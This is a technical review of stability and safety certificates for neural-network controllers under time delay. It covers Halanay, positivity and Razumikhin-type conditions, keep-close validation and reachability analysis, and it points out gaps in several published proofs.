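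Certificates from trained energy functions usually lack the first of these numbers. Proving only that dV/dt is negative doesn't show that V falls fast enough to compensate for a late command. The verifier must instead prove the stronger inequality with α, which is harder to satisfy and to prove. The check also leaves out a small zone around the target, so the derived bound guarantees only that the machine gets close to that zone. A separate analysis using the network's slope at the target has to cover the rest.

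The method of Wei and colleagues comes closest to what is needed. It deals with systems without delay, but it requires V to fall at a specified rate despite any disturbance below a known limit, which may depend on the current state. Under Razumikhin's condition, a late command acts as such a disturbance, with a limit proportional to τ|x|. One could therefore choose τ, train V and the controller together against that disturbance, and check the result in the original number of dimensions.

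## Can a neural controller be certified for every delay?

Some loops with a neural controller have a certificate that holds for every delay. Checking one takes only a few lines of arithmetic, because the calculation doesn't involve the delay or require storing the loop's history. However, the machine and the network must meet severe restrictions.

### Bounding the size of the network's output

Take a machine with one state and some damping a > 0 of its own:

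x'(t) = −a x(t) + Φ(x(t−τ)), with Φ(0) = 0.

The Lipschitz constant ℓ of a network is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input. Since Φ(0) = 0, the size of the output Φ(y) is at most ℓ|y|, so |x| grows at a rate of at most −a|x(t)| + ℓ|x(t−τ)|.

Halanay proved in 1966 that a quantity decays exponentially if its rate of change is at most −a times its present value plus ℓ times its largest value in the last τ seconds, with ℓ < a. Liu, Lu and Chen restate this result in *New criterion of asymptotic stability for delay systems* (2014). Any network with a Lipschitz constant below a therefore keeps this machine stable for every delay. The delay may also vary within any finite bound, because the inequality already uses the largest recent value.

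For a network with tanh neurons, the product of the largest singular value of each weight matrix is an easily computed upper limit on ℓ. The network −2.5 tanh(2y) has ℓ = 2 × 2.5 = 5, so the machine's damping must exceed 5. Liu and colleagues also let a and ℓ vary over time, and prove that a may temporarily fall below ℓ if those periods are short enough compared with the periods in which a is clearly larger.

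A network that passes this test can't achieve much. If a = 3 and a constant disturbance adds 1 to x', the machine settles at an offset of 1/3 without a controller, and no certified network can bring that below 1/6. The network may also slow the machine's recovery. With a slope of −2 and a delay of 1 s, deviations decay at 0.54 per second, compared with 3 per second when the network is switched off. Like the test for intrinsic stability, this one doesn't depend on the sign of the network's response, so it only admits networks that are too weak to destabilize the machine.

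If the network's slope at the target is steeper than −a, the linearised loop lies in the bottom wedge of the (a, b) plane. The critical delay there is finite, so even a better proof could not certify the controller for every delay.

With several states, the condition becomes ‖B‖ ℓ ‖C‖ < a, where −a is the largest eigenvalue of (A0 + A0ᵀ)/2. This is Mori's criterion with the network in place of A1. If the machine also has its own delayed term, the condition becomes ‖A1‖ + ‖B‖ ℓ ‖C‖ < a. The test then adds the bounds on the machine's delayed term and the network's output, even if the network cancels most of that term.

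### Using the sign as well

Montazeri and Siami give a certificate that takes such cancellation into account. It applies to the loop

x'(t) = A0 x(t) + A1 x(t−τ) + B Φ(C x(t−τ))

and uses a sector bound for the whole network,

γ1 y ≤ Φ(y) ≤ γ2 y,

for all nonnegative measurements y up to some limit. For a network that pushes back towards the target, both numbers are negative. γ1 then describes its strongest response and γ2 its weakest. For −2.5 tanh(2y) and y between 0 and 1, they are −5 and −2.41.

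For a network with several layers, the method first computes the range of every neuron's input. It then carries a lower and an upper bound, both proportional to y, from layer to layer. A negative weight swaps the two bounds. At each neuron, the method multiplies the bounds by the extreme values of tanh(v)/v over the range of the neuron's input v, or uses a wider, symmetric bound if v can have either sign. The bounds after the last layer are γ1 and γ2. The formula in the paper's theorem multiplies the results for all layers together again, which counts the earlier layers more than once. The method needs a network without added constants, because a constant b inside the network would enter these bounds as b/y, which grows without limit near the target.

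The certificate has three conditions:

- A0 is Metzler, and B and C have no negative entries.
- A1 + Bγ1C has no negative entries.
- H = A0 + A1 + Bγ2C is Hurwitz.

If the conditions hold and the state starts from a small enough nonnegative history, it stays nonnegative and tends to zero for every constant delay. The term A1x(t−τ) is like material that returns to the tanks after τ seconds, and the network is like a valve that removes some of it. The second condition ensures that the valve never removes more than arrives, so the amount in a tank never becomes negative. The third ensures that the valve removes enough even when it responds most weakly.

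The proof uses a functional that is linear in the state, which works because no state is ever negative. Since H is Metzler and Hurwitz, there is a vector v with positive entries for which every entry of vᵀH is negative. With wᵀ = vᵀ(A1 + Bγ2C), the functional is

W = vᵀx(t) + ∫ wᵀx(s) ds,

where the integral covers the last τ seconds. By the upper sector bound, the first term changes at a rate of at most vᵀA0x(t) + wᵀx(t−τ). The integral adds wᵀx(t) − wᵀx(t−τ). The delayed parts cancel, which leaves

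dW/dt ≤ vᵀHx(t).

The right side is negative unless x(t) is zero, and it doesn't contain the delay.

### The three-state example

Montazeri and Siami test the certificate on a machine with

A0 = [−8, 2, 1; 3, −10, 2; 1, 2, −8].

Every entry of A1 is 3, and B is a column of ones. C is a row of ones, so y is the sum of the three states. Each row of A0 adds up to −5 and each row of A1 to 9, so without a controller or delay, three equal states would grow at a rate of 4 per second. The neural network was trained to imitate a conventional controller, and its sector bounds for y between 0 and 4.5 are γ1 = −3 and γ2 = −2.44.

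The conditions are easy to check by hand. Every entry of A1 + Bγ1C is 3 − 3 = 0, which satisfies the second condition with no margin. Every entry of A1 + Bγ2C is 0.56, so each row of H sums to −5 + 3 × 0.56 = −3.32. When all rows of a Metzler matrix have the same sum, that sum is its rightmost eigenvalue, so H is Hurwitz. With v = (1, 1, 1), the functional is y(t) plus 1.68 times the integral of y over the last τ seconds, and its derivative is at most −2.32x₁ − 4.32x₂ − 3.32x₃.

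The delay does little harm because the network cancels most of the delayed term. The machine's own delayed term adds 3y(t−τ) to each state, and the network subtracts between 2.44 and 3 times y(t−τ), leaving at most 0.56y(t−τ). A network with a slope of exactly −3 would remove the delayed term and leave x' = A0x. The example is consistent with the rule that A0 must be Hurwitz, because the instability that the network removes comes entirely from A1.

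Montazeri and Siami simulated this loop at delays of 0.2, 2, 8 and 16 s, starting from 100 random constant histories at each delay, and report that the results agree with the theorem. The test took 53 to 56 microseconds. Their IQC method took 2.22 s, about 40,000 times as long, for the one delay it could certify.

The positivity test is fast because it only checks the signs of some entries and the eigenvalues of a three-by-three matrix, once for all delays. But the comparison is not very informative about other loops, because the paper's IQC method stores the entire delay line and the example has exactly the structure that the positivity test requires. The test would always fail for the drone, although it would run just as fast.

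The test also works well with uncertain matrices. In a second version of the example, every entry of A0 and A1 may be up to 0.5 larger. Those 18 entries have 262,144 combinations of extreme values, but larger entries can only slow the decay in a positive system, so the Hurwitz condition only needs checking for the matrix with every entry at its maximum. Its rows add up to −3.5 + 3 × 1.06 = −0.32, so the certificate holds, but narrowly, and it would fail with γ2 = −2.3. The theorem for this case is stated for global stability, but the sector holds only for y up to 4.5, so the guarantee can only be local.

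### How fast the loop settles

The functional shows that the state tends to zero. To prove exponential stability, Montazeri and Siami also derive a decay rate of ε/(1 + βτ). Here ε is a number for which vᵀHx ≤ −εvᵀx, and β is the largest ratio of an entry of w to the matching entry of v.

The derivation assumes that every time interval, however short, contains a moment when V = vᵀx equals its own maximum over the last τ seconds. A steadily decaying V never equals that maximum. If V = e^(−t), for example, the maximum is always e^τ times the present value.

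The decay rate is also wrong. The loop x'(t) = −3x(t) + 0.5x(t−τ) satisfies the theorem's conditions. At a delay of 10 s, the formula gives a rate of 2.5/(1 + 5), or about 0.42 per second, but the slowest root gives only 0.17 per second.

A comparison argument fixes the proof. *Exponential Stability of Homogeneous Positive Systems of Degree One With Time-Varying Delays* (Feyzmahdavian, Charalambous and Johansson, 2013) uses this argument for linear positive systems and a class of nonlinear ones. It also applies to the network because Φ(y) never exceeds γ2y.

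Write M for A1 + Bγ2C, and choose a vector v with positive entries for which every entry of Hv is negative. Suppose the history lies between 0 and cv for some number c. As with the two tanks, give each state a ceiling, but let it sink over time as c vᵢ e^(−ηt), and suppose xᵢ is the first state to touch its ceiling. At that moment the other states are no higher than theirs. The delayed states are no higher than the ceilings were τ seconds earlier, which is e^(ητ) times as high as now. So xᵢ changes at a rate of at most

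c e^(−ηt) [(A0v)ᵢ + e^(ητ)(Mv)ᵢ].

The ceiling itself changes at the rate −η c vᵢ e^(−ηt). If

(A0v)ᵢ + e^(ητ)(Mv)ᵢ < −ηvᵢ for every i,

then xᵢ is falling faster than its ceiling and can't cross it. For η = 0 the inequality only requires every entry of Hv to be negative, which is true by the choice of v, so it also holds for some small positive η. The loop is therefore exponentially stable at every delay. The argument still works if the delay varies between 0 and τ, as long as it remains the same for A1 and the network.

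Bokharaie and Mason use a similar comparison for nonlinear positive systems, but without a linear bound. They replace each rate of change with the largest value it could take if the other states and the delayed states were the same or smaller. In the resulting system, larger states always lead to larger states later, even if this is not true of the original system.

In the three-state example with v = (1, 1, 1), the inequality becomes −5 + 1.68e^(ητ) < −η. The table compares the resulting decay rates with those from the printed formula for the same v.

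| Delay | Comparison argument | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 2.3 per second | 1.7 per second |
| 2 s | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 8 s | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 16 s | 0.067 | 0.083 |

A linear controller with slope −2.44 belongs to the sector, and under it deviations decay at exactly the rates in the middle column when the three states start out equal. The formula therefore overstates the decay rate for delays of 2 s and above. At a delay of 16 s, a deviation takes about 10 s to halve, compared with 0.2 s without delay.

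The choice of v affects the guaranteed rate. In a two-state example with delays of up to 6 s, Feyzmahdavian and colleagues first used the eigenvector that gives the fastest rate without delay, which guaranteed 0.058 per second. They then used convex optimisation to find a vector that guaranteed 0.084 per second.

### Where the certificate holds

The sector in the example is known only for y up to 4.5, so a complete proof has to show that y never exceeds 4.5. Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami (2025) point out in *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* that, even without delay, a trajectory can start inside the region where the sector holds and leave it before settling. They propose limiting the starting measurement to the largest y in the region multiplied by the ratio of the smallest to the largest entry of v.

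That rule works if y is the sum of the states, as it is here, but the proof doesn't justify it for other measurements. If the sensor measures only one state, y can start at zero and then rise a long way because a large unmeasured state feeds into it.

The limit that the functional W places on the initial y shrinks as the delay τ grows. For a constant history, W starts at (1 + 1.68τ) times the initial y, and y can never exceed that value. At a delay of 16 s, this guarantees that y stays below 4.5 only if it starts below about 0.16. The comparison argument gives a much larger region, which doesn't depend on the delay. If every state in the history lies between 0 and 1.5, each stays in that range, so y stays at or below 4.5.

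In this example, the columns of A0 sum to −4, −6 and −5, so for nonnegative states y' is at most −4y(t) + 1.68y(t−τ). Halanay's inequality then implies that every trajectory settles if its history is nonnegative and keeps y at or below 4.5. The whole region covered by the sector bound is therefore a region of attraction for every delay.

Montazeri and Siami's theorem applies only to histories with no negative state, and most of their simulated histories have at least one. They drew each state at random between −1.5 and 1.5, so on average only one history in eight has no negative state.

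The comparison argument can cover the others if the ceilings apply to the absolute values |xᵢ|, as Feyzmahdavian and colleagues do for linear systems that are not positive. The sector condition must then also hold for negative y, which it does for a tanh network without added constants because Φ(−y) = −Φ(y). For each state, the sum of the machine's delayed term and the network's output is then at most 0.56|y(t−τ)| in absolute value, and the rest of the calculation is unchanged.

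Used this way, the argument no longer requires the condition on A1 + Bγ1C. It certifies any network for which Φ(y)/y stays between −4.66 and −1.34. The positivity test rejects every network whose lower bound γ1 is below −3, although the loop would remain stable with a slightly steeper network.

### When the two delays differ

All these proofs require the machine's own delayed term and the network's command to have the same delay. This can be realistic when the delay comes from a long pipe with a fast sensor and a valve at its outlet, because the network then responds to the material just arriving there. But if the network's delay comes from a camera and a computer, it is unrelated to how long the material spends in the pipe.

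Suppose, then, that the coupling in A1 acts immediately and only the network is late. If the three states are equal and the network has a slope of −2.7, each state obeys

x'(t) = 4x(t) − 8.1x(t−τ).

The formula for one state gives a critical delay of arccos(4/8.1)/√(8.1² − 4²), or about 0.15 s. The same machine and network would settle even with a delay of 16 s if both terms had that same delay.

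One can also calculate how large a difference between the delays is acceptable. With a delay of τ₁ in the machine and τ₂ in the network, the equation is

x'(t) = −5x(t) + 9x(t−τ₁) − 8.1x(t−τ₂).

At frequency ω, the two delayed terms together multiply the size of an oscillation by |9 − 8.1e^(−iω(τ₂−τ₁))|. If this is less than √(25 + ω²) at every frequency, no root can reach the imaginary axis, whatever the value of τ₁. This condition holds if the two delays differ by less than about 0.14 s. If they differ by more, the loop is not stable for some τ₁. So even with a certificate for every common delay, the engineer still has to keep the difference between the delays below this bound. If the material's travel time didn't count towards the network's delay, the folding robot's 127 ms would just meet the bound, but the remote car's 500 ms would not.

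The positivity certificate is of little use for the many machines that have no delayed term of their own. When A1 = 0, its second condition requires Bγ1C to have no negative entries. B and C have no negative entries either, so any network that affects the machine can only push the state away from its target. The matrix H is then A0 plus a matrix without negative entries, so it can be Hurwitz only if A0 already is. This means the machine must settle without the network's help, and the network can only slow the settling. The Lipschitz certificate allows the network to push the state weakly towards its target, but it also requires A0 to be Hurwitz, which rules out the camera-guided drone.

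## Can a neural controller be certified up to a delay bound?

A machine that depends on delayed commands for its stability can have at most a delay-dependent certificate. Zhou and colleagues presented their certificate at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They knew of only one notable earlier attempt at a rigorous guarantee for learned controllers under delay, the positivity certificate. They train energy functions for a group of machines and check a discrete-time version of Razumikhin's condition, but this condition has a gap that needs repair.

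### Agents that receive each other's states late

The group consists of N agents, such as vehicles following one another closely in a platoon. Agent i has a state x_i and a neural controller. Its state at step k+1 depends on its state and command at step k, a disturbance d_i, and older states of its neighbours. The delay may differ between links but is at most τ_max steps.

Only the messages between agents are late. Each agent senses its own state and carries out its own commands without delay, so the setting resembles the machine with a fast onboard sensor and a slow network. The setting doesn't cover a drone whose own camera data arrives late.

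Zhou and colleagues aim for scalable input-to-state stability. Without disturbances every agent should settle, and with disturbances every agent should stay within a limit that depends on their size but not on N. Each agent gets an energy V_i(x_i), which is zero at the target and grows with the distance from it. The decrease condition applies to agent i at step k if none of the energies of the agent and its neighbours over the last τ_max steps exceeds p V_i(x_i(k)), where p is slightly above 1. In that case the next energy must satisfy

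V_i(x_i(k+1)) ≤ Σ γ_ij V_j(x_j(k)) + ψ|d_i(k)|.

The sum runs over the agent itself and its neighbours. The weight γ_ij limits how much agent j's energy can contribute to agent i's, and each agent's weights must add up to at most 1 − ε, which is a small-gain condition. An agent with a weight of 0.6 for itself and 0.15 for each of two neighbours has a total of 0.9, so without disturbances its next energy is at least 10% below the largest of the three current energies.

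### A loop that passes the test and diverges

In continuous time, Razumikhin's condition doesn't need to hold for histories in which the past energy is much larger than the present energy. The present energy changes continuously, so it can't return to its old maximum without first passing through levels where the condition applies. In discrete time, the energy can jump over those levels in one step.

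Take two agents with one state each and a delay of one step:

x₁(k+1) = 2 max(0, |x₂(k−1)| − p|x₁(k)|)

x₂(k+1) = 2 max(0, |x₁(k−1)| − p|x₂(k)|).

Let the energies be |x₁| and |x₂|. Whenever the decrease condition applies to an agent, the bracket is zero and the agent moves straight to its target, so the inequality holds for any weights. But if both agents were at 1 one step ago and are at 0 now, they move to 2, then to 0, 4, 0, 8 and so on. The loop meets every requirement of the theorem and diverges, so the theorem is false as stated. When the condition doesn't apply, the proof bounds the present energy by past energies, but nothing bounds the energy at the next step.

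The gap matters in practice because Zhou and colleagues set p to 1.01. If an agent's energy falls by more than 1% per step, the condition never applies to it, so the test places no restriction on its next state.

Mo, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Razumikhin-type ISS Lyapunov function and small gain theorem*, give a discrete-time condition without this gap. For a system without disturbances it is

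V(x(k+1)) ≤ κ · (the largest of V(x(k)), V(x(k−1)), …, V(x(k−M))),

with κ < 1 and M at least as large as the longest delay. It has to hold at every step, whatever the history. Each new energy is then at most κ times the largest of the last M + 1, so after M + 1 steps the largest recent energy has shrunk by at least that factor. Mo and colleagues also prove a converse: if a system is exponentially stable in this sense, some energy function satisfies a condition of this type.

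The same idea repairs the test for groups of agents. The repaired test replaces each V_j(x_j(k)) on the right-hand side with agent j's largest energy over the last τ_max + 1 steps, and requires the inequality to hold for every history. If the weights still add up to at most 1 − ε, the largest energy in the group falls to at most 1 − ε times its previous value every τ_max + 1 steps, for any number of agents. The verifier already receives the delayed states, so it needs no additional inputs. The diverging pair correctly fails this test.

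### A small neural controller certified this way

The condition of Mo and colleagues also works when a machine's own measurements are late. Suppose the drone with the network −2.5 tanh(2y) updates its command every 0.05 s from a measurement that is up to three steps old, and the delay may change at every step. Within 1 m of the mark the network acts like a gain between 2.41 and 5, so

x(k+1) = x(k) − c x(k−d),

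with c between 0.12 and 0.25 and d at most 3. We can rewrite the right-hand side as (1 − c)x(k) + c(x(k) − x(k−d)). Let m be the largest distance from the mark over the last seven positions. The drone moves at most 0.25m per step, so x(k) and x(k−d) differ by at most 0.75m, and

|x(k+1)| ≤ (1 − c)m + 0.75cm = (1 − 0.25c)m ≤ 0.97m.

This is the required condition with V = |x|, κ = 0.97 and M = 6. So a drone that starts from a steady hover within 1 m stays within 1 m, where the bounds on the gain hold, and settles. Since the drone holds each command for one step, the data in use can be almost 0.2 s old. Yorke's theorem allows a delay of 0.3 s for this drone, but its proof needs a single state. The guaranteed decay is very slow, at 3% every seven steps.

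An energy of the present state also yields a Krasovskii-type energy of the whole history. Let λ = κ^(1/(M+1)), and let W(k) be the largest of the values λ^s V(x(k−s)) for s from 0 to M. W then shrinks by at least the factor λ at every step, because each old term gains another factor of λ and the new term V(x(k+1)) is at most κλ^(−M)W(k) = λW(k).

One could instead train a network to compute a functional directly from the lifted state. This would allow more general functionals, but the verifier would again have to search a space that grows with the delay. Mo and colleagues prefer Razumikhin energies for this reason.

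### Training the energies

Zhou and colleagues train the controllers, the energies and the weights γ_ij together. The loss, the number that training minimises, has three parts:

- The first penalises differences between the new controller and an existing one that works well.
- The second penalises energies that are too small or too large for the distance from the target.
- The third penalises states where the decrease condition applies but the inequality fails. It measures how far some past energy exceeds p V_i and how much room the inequality leaves, takes the larger of the two numbers, and adds a penalty if that number is below a small margin.

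The training data are 30,000 simulated trajectories of 50 steps each. The simulator places every agent at its target for the time before each trajectory starts. After training, a verifier searches for histories that violate the conditions and adds them to the data, and then training resumes, for up to 100 rounds. The controllers and energies are small three-layer networks with 64 units per hidden layer.

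### From grid points to all histories

The verifier estimates which histories the group can reach from a given set of starting histories, and checks only those. It computes a range for each agent's state at each step and each delay, then covers every combination of values in those ranges. Some of these combinations never occur, but the check is still sound as long as the ranges contain every value the states can reach.

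The program checks a grid of points within the ranges and uses a Lipschitz constant L to extend the result to the points in between. If every history is within ε_g of a grid point, and the difference between the two sides of the inequality changes by at most L per unit of distance, then the inequality holds throughout the ranges as long as it holds at every grid point with a margin of Lε_g. The test for whether the condition applies needs a similar margin. Zhou and colleagues use a grid step of 0.05 for the delayed histories. A vehicle that depends only on the one ahead has eight inputs when τ_max is 1, so ε_g is 0.07, and 24 inputs when τ_max is 5, so ε_g is 0.12.

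The check has two stages. While some agent's energy is above a level R, the verifier uses the conditional test on reachable histories. Once all energies are at or below R, it requires the inequality to hold unconditionally. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the group's energies fall below R within a calculated number of steps and stay there.

The second stage also has a gap, because its grid contains only the agents' present states and the disturbance, while the next state also depends on delayed states. The appendix doesn't fill this gap, because its proof for the second stage uses the same inputs. Suppose two agents obey x₁(k+1) = 0.5x₁(k) + 0.4x₂(k−s) and the same equation with the agents swapped, and let R be 0.15, the value in the experiments. If both agents are at 0.1 now but s steps ago agent 2 was at 1, agent 1 moves to 0.45, far above R. To rule this out, the second stage would have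 to begin only once all energies have been at or below R for the last τ_max + 1 steps, and its grid would have to include the delayed states.

The second stage also can't succeed near the target. At the target, every energy is zero now and, without a disturbance, at the next step too, so the inequality with its margin becomes 0 ≤ −Lε_g, which is false. Shifting the grid so that no point lies on the target doesn't help, because the margin is larger than anything the energies at the nearest grid point can contribute. Zhou and colleagues report runs that finish, so their program must differ from the printed theorem. Checking that each next energy is at most R would be enough to show that the group stays below R, and near the target that check can pass with a margin.

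Zhou and colleagues allow sampling-based methods for computing the reachable histories, provided that the method yields a guaranteed outer bound. In their experiments, they set the disturbance to zero and simulated the loop, but simulated trajectories alone don't give such a bound.

They also followed the group for only 50 steps because they assumed a decay factor of 0.95 per step. With p = 1.01, their formula gives a factor of at least 0.995 when τ_max is 1 and 0.998 when it is 5. The same fall in energy could take about 515 and 1,550 steps, respectively.

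Finally, the method is meant for agents with unknown dynamics, but Zhou and colleagues obtain the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics from an analytic model. Human drivers in the platoon follow an unknown rule, and the drones' dynamics are estimated from data, so a proof for either group would at best hold for a model of the agents rather than the agents themselves.

### Reusing a certificate for a larger group

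Suppose every agent in a large group has the same dynamics, arrangement of neighbours and delays as some agent in a smaller, certified group. We can then copy the energies and weights from the smaller group to the larger one. Each agent's inequality involves only that agent and its neighbours, so it also holds in the large group, as long as the copies are consistent where neighbourhoods overlap.

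A platoon of identical vehicles that each follow the one ahead can grow in this way. A star-shaped network can't, because its hub communicates with all the other agents and so gains a neighbour whenever one is added. Within a star, though, the outer agents are interchangeable, so only the hub and one of them need checking. Vehicles with different engines or links with different delays would each need their own check.

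Since the copying involves only individual inequalities, it works equally well with the repaired condition.

### Verification times and control errors

Zhou and colleagues timed the verifier on platoons, drone formations and microgrids (small power networks whose inverters must keep a common frequency). The table gives the average times in seconds. All tests without the restriction to reachable histories exceeded the five-hour limit, with or without reuse.

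| Group | With reuse, τ_max = 1 | With reuse, τ_max = 5 | Without reuse, τ_max = 1 | Without reuse, τ_max = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 vehicles | 385 | 372 | 4,753 | 4,635 |
| 50 vehicles | 377 | 380 | over 5 h | over 5 h |
| 10 drones | 1,114 | 1,243 | 11,295 | 10,868 |
| 50 drones | 1,044 | 1,106 | over 5 h | over 5 h |
| 6 inverters | 1,998 | 1,970 | 8,931 | 8,853 |
| 50 inverters | 1,999 | 1,961 | over 5 h | over 5 h |

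With reuse, the times hardly depend on the number of agents, as one would expect if the verifier checks only a few representatives.

It is harder to explain why the times don't depend on the delay, since going from one step of delay to five triples the number of inputs. Even with only two grid values per input, a vehicle's grid would grow from 256 points to about 17 million. Perhaps most of the reachable ranges were narrower than one grid step, or the program checked fewer points than the theorem requires. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many points they checked.

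They also measured the controllers' root-mean-square distance from the target in simulation. In the platoon, with a disturbance of 4 m/s, this error fell by 23%, from 1.05 with the original controller to 0.81 with the new one. With 7 m/s, it fell by 20%. Most of this improvement doesn't depend on the new certificate, because a controller trained with an earlier type of certificate had errors only 6% and 2% larger than the new controller's.

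For the microgrid, the error fell by 12% after a small initial disturbance and by 3% after a larger one. For the drones, it fell by about 0.05%, from 34.584 to 34.568. A conventional predictor had a lower error for the drones, 34.211, but it needs a model of them.

All of these tests compared the controllers under disturbances, but the verification runs assumed none. Even if those proofs were sound, they would not cover the test conditions.

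### Keeping close to a trusted loop

In *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, Zenati and Aouf (2026) use a linear loop with a conventional controller as a reference and calculate how far the neural loop can deviate from it. Both loops start from the same state, so the deviation starts at zero.

Let ζ be the difference between the actual state x and the reference state x̂. It obeys

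ζ' = Aζ + Bμ + B̃δ,

where δ represents whatever the machine's linear model leaves out, and μ is the difference between the two controllers' commands. Zenati and Aouf split μ into two parts. One is the difference between the network's commands at x and at x̂. By the mean value theorem it equals ζ times the network's slope at some point between the two states. The other is the training error, the difference between the two controllers at the same state x̂. They approximate it by a linear function plus a small remainder.

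The network has now disappeared from the equation, except for a slope that varies within known limits. IQCs describe δ and the remainder, and an LMI then yields a number γ for which

‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ γ √(‖d‖² + ‖x̂‖²).

Here y and ŷ are the outputs of the two loops, d is the reference signal, and ‖·‖ is a signal's total size over time, as in the small-gain theorem. A second pair of matrix inequalities limits the largest deviation at any moment.

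Delays are among the uncertainties that the method allows, since IQCs can describe them. A simple case shows how this could work. Let the drone follow a moving mark d with x'(t) = k(d(t) − x(t−τ)), starting at rest with the mark at zero, and let the reference be the same loop without delay. The deviation e obeys e' = −ke + kw, where w = x(t) − x(t−τ). The size of e is at most that of w, which is at most τ times that of x'. Therefore

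‖e‖ ≤ kτ(‖d‖ + ‖x̂‖ + ‖e‖),

and if kτ < 1 we get γ = √2 kτ/(1 − kτ). With k = 5 per second and a delay of 20 ms, γ is about 0.16. It grows without limit as the delay approaches 0.2 s, the small-gain bound.

But neither of Zenati and Aouf's two worked examples contains a delay, and their controller acts on the present state. They acknowledge that the results don't explicitly account for computational delays or sampling. So the method has not yet certified a neural controller up to a delay bound.

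The examples also have problems that are unrelated to delay. In one of them, a network with 13 hidden neurons controls a robot arm that swings under gravity:

θ'' = −10 sin θ − 2θ' + u.

The reported γ is 0.040, so the deviation would be at most 4% of the combined size of the reference signal and the reference angle. But the slopes printed in the paper imply that near θ = 0 the network's command rises by 11.21 per radian, which pushes the arm away from the target, while gravity pulls it back by only 10 per radian. The arm would then be unstable at the target, and no finite γ could exist. In the published simulations the arm follows its reference closely, so the printed slopes probably don't belong to the simulated controller.

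Zenati and Aouf then use γ to draw a band around the reference trajectory and conclude that the arm stays inside it. A limit on the deviation's total size doesn't justify that conclusion, because a deviation of 1 radian that lasts 0.0001 s has a total size of only 0.01. The band requires a limit on the largest deviation, but the examples report only γ.

The other example is a lander descending through the Martian atmosphere. Its controller has three hidden layers of 40 neurons, and the calculated γ is between 10% and 20% for the three position coordinates and between 1% and 2.5% for the velocities. In 100 simulated descents, the lander missed its site by up to 170 m in one horizontal direction and 460 m in the other. One of the plotted runs stays inside its band but is labelled a failed landing, so the band was too wide to distinguish a good landing from a bad one.

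### Learned models, irregular measurements and predictors

Machine learning researchers used Razumikhin's method before Zhou and colleagues applied it to controllers. In 2021 Schlaginhaufen, Wenk, Krause and Dörfler published *Learning stable deep dynamics models for partially observed or delayed dynamical systems*, in which the learned model itself must be stable. This requirement is useful if the real system is already known to settle.

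Proving that a model is stable doesn't prove that a controller stabilises the real machine. Suppose we record a drone for a few seconds with kτ = 1.58, just beyond the stability limit of π/2. Its swings grow so slowly that a model with kτ = 1.56 fits the recording almost as well, and a training method restricted to stable models would produce something like it. A certificate for the controller would also need a bound on the difference between the model and the machine.

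*Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications* (2025) addresses the lack of guaranteed regions of attraction for loops in which a neural controller receives measurements at irregular intervals. If the controller holds each measurement until the next one arrives, the delay grows from zero during each interval and then resets, so a limit on the interval is also a bound on this sawtooth delay. The bound doesn't include additional delay from a camera, a network link or computation.

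*IQC-Based Output-Feedback Control of LPV Systems with Time-Varying Input Delays* (2026) covers machines whose commands arrive after a varying delay and whose linear model changes with a parameter. It does not cover neural controllers, but the keep-close equation is also a linear model that changes with a parameter, the network's slope, so the two methods might be combined. The paper notes that most IQC results for delayed systems analyse a given loop and few help to design the controller. *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, which introduced the positivity certificate, reports an IQC certificate for a neural loop, but only for a single delay of 0.07 s.

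The most general theorems are about neural predictors. *Delay compensation of multi-input distinct delay nonlinear systems via neural operators* (2025) extends the earlier results to machines with several inputs, each with its own delay, such as a robot whose motors respond at different speeds. It proves semiglobal practical stability and, like the earlier work, shows that a sufficiently accurate network exists.

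Bhan and colleagues point out that their analysis for a known delay holds for any predictor that meets the error limit, however it was built. Certifying a particular trained network would still require proof that it meets the limit. For the six-state machine with two inputs and a delay of ten steps, that proof would again require a search over 26 dimensions.

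## How are collisions and broken limits ruled out under delay?

A car travels at 20 m/s, and its brakes respond 0.3 s after the camera records an obstacle. The car covers 6 m before it starts to slow, and braking at 8 m/s² takes another 25 m, so it hits any stationary obstacle that comes into view less than 31 m ahead. A stability certificate doesn't rule out such a collision. The drone with k = 5 per second and a delay of 0.25 s has a certificate but still flies 0.75 m past its target.

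At speed v and braking deceleration b, the car needs a distance of vτ + v²/(2b) to stop. The last column of the table gives the highest speed at which it can stop for an obstacle first seen 40 m ahead.

| Delay | Distance before the brakes respond, at 20 m/s | Total stopping distance, at 20 m/s | Highest safe speed for 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 25 m | 25.3 m/s |
| 0.3 s | 6 m | 31 m | 23.0 m/s |
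| 0.5 s | 10 m | 35 m | 21.6 m/s |
| 2 s | 40 m | 65 m | 13.9 m/s |
| 10 s | 200 m | 225 m | 3.9 m/s |

At a fixed speed, the distance the car covers before the brakes respond grows without limit as the delay grows. With a delay of more than 2 s, the car covers the 40 m to the obstacle before any command based on seeing it can take effect. So no certificate that holds for every delay can rule out hitting an obstacle first seen at a fixed distance, however good the controller is. The car can drive more slowly when the delay is longer, but choosing a safe speed requires knowing how long the delay can be.

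A limit can hold for every delay if keeping it doesn't require the loop to react to anything new. In the three-state loop of Montazeri and Siami, suppose the states have stayed between 0 and 1.5 for the last τ seconds and nothing outside the loop disturbs them. By the comparison argument, they then stay in that range and never break a limit of 1.5, whatever τ is.

### Following every possible motion

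Reachability analysis can prove that a loop never enters a forbidden region by computing all the states the loop could be in at each moment. The exact set of states is rarely computable, so most tools compute a larger set that contains it, called an over-approximation. If the larger set doesn't overlap the forbidden region, the loop never enters that region. An under-approximation contains only states that the loop can reach, so if it overlaps the forbidden region, the loop is unsafe.

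With a constant delay τ, the method of steps reduces the problem to a sequence of ordinary differential equations. During the first τ seconds, the delayed state is known from the starting history. The solution over that interval then supplies the delayed state for the next τ seconds, and so on. For the drone with k = 5 and τ = 0.25 s, initially hovering at a distance x₀ from the mark, the position after s seconds is x₀(1 − 5s) in the first interval. In the second interval it is x₀(−0.25 − 5s + 12.5s²), with s counted from the start of that interval. The position reaches its minimum of −0.75x₀ at 0.45 s after the start, which matches the overshoot of 0.75x₀ found earlier.

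If x₀ can be anything between 0.9 and 1.1 m and a wall stands 1 m beyond the mark, the drone is between 0.675 and 0.825 m past the mark at 0.45 s, so it misses the wall. This result depends on following the whole history of each possible flight. A tool that stores only a range of positions for each moment must include a drone that starts at 0.9 m and then flies as fast as one that started at 1.1 m. The tool's range at 0.45 s is 0.375 to 1.125 m past the mark, so it can't rule out a collision.

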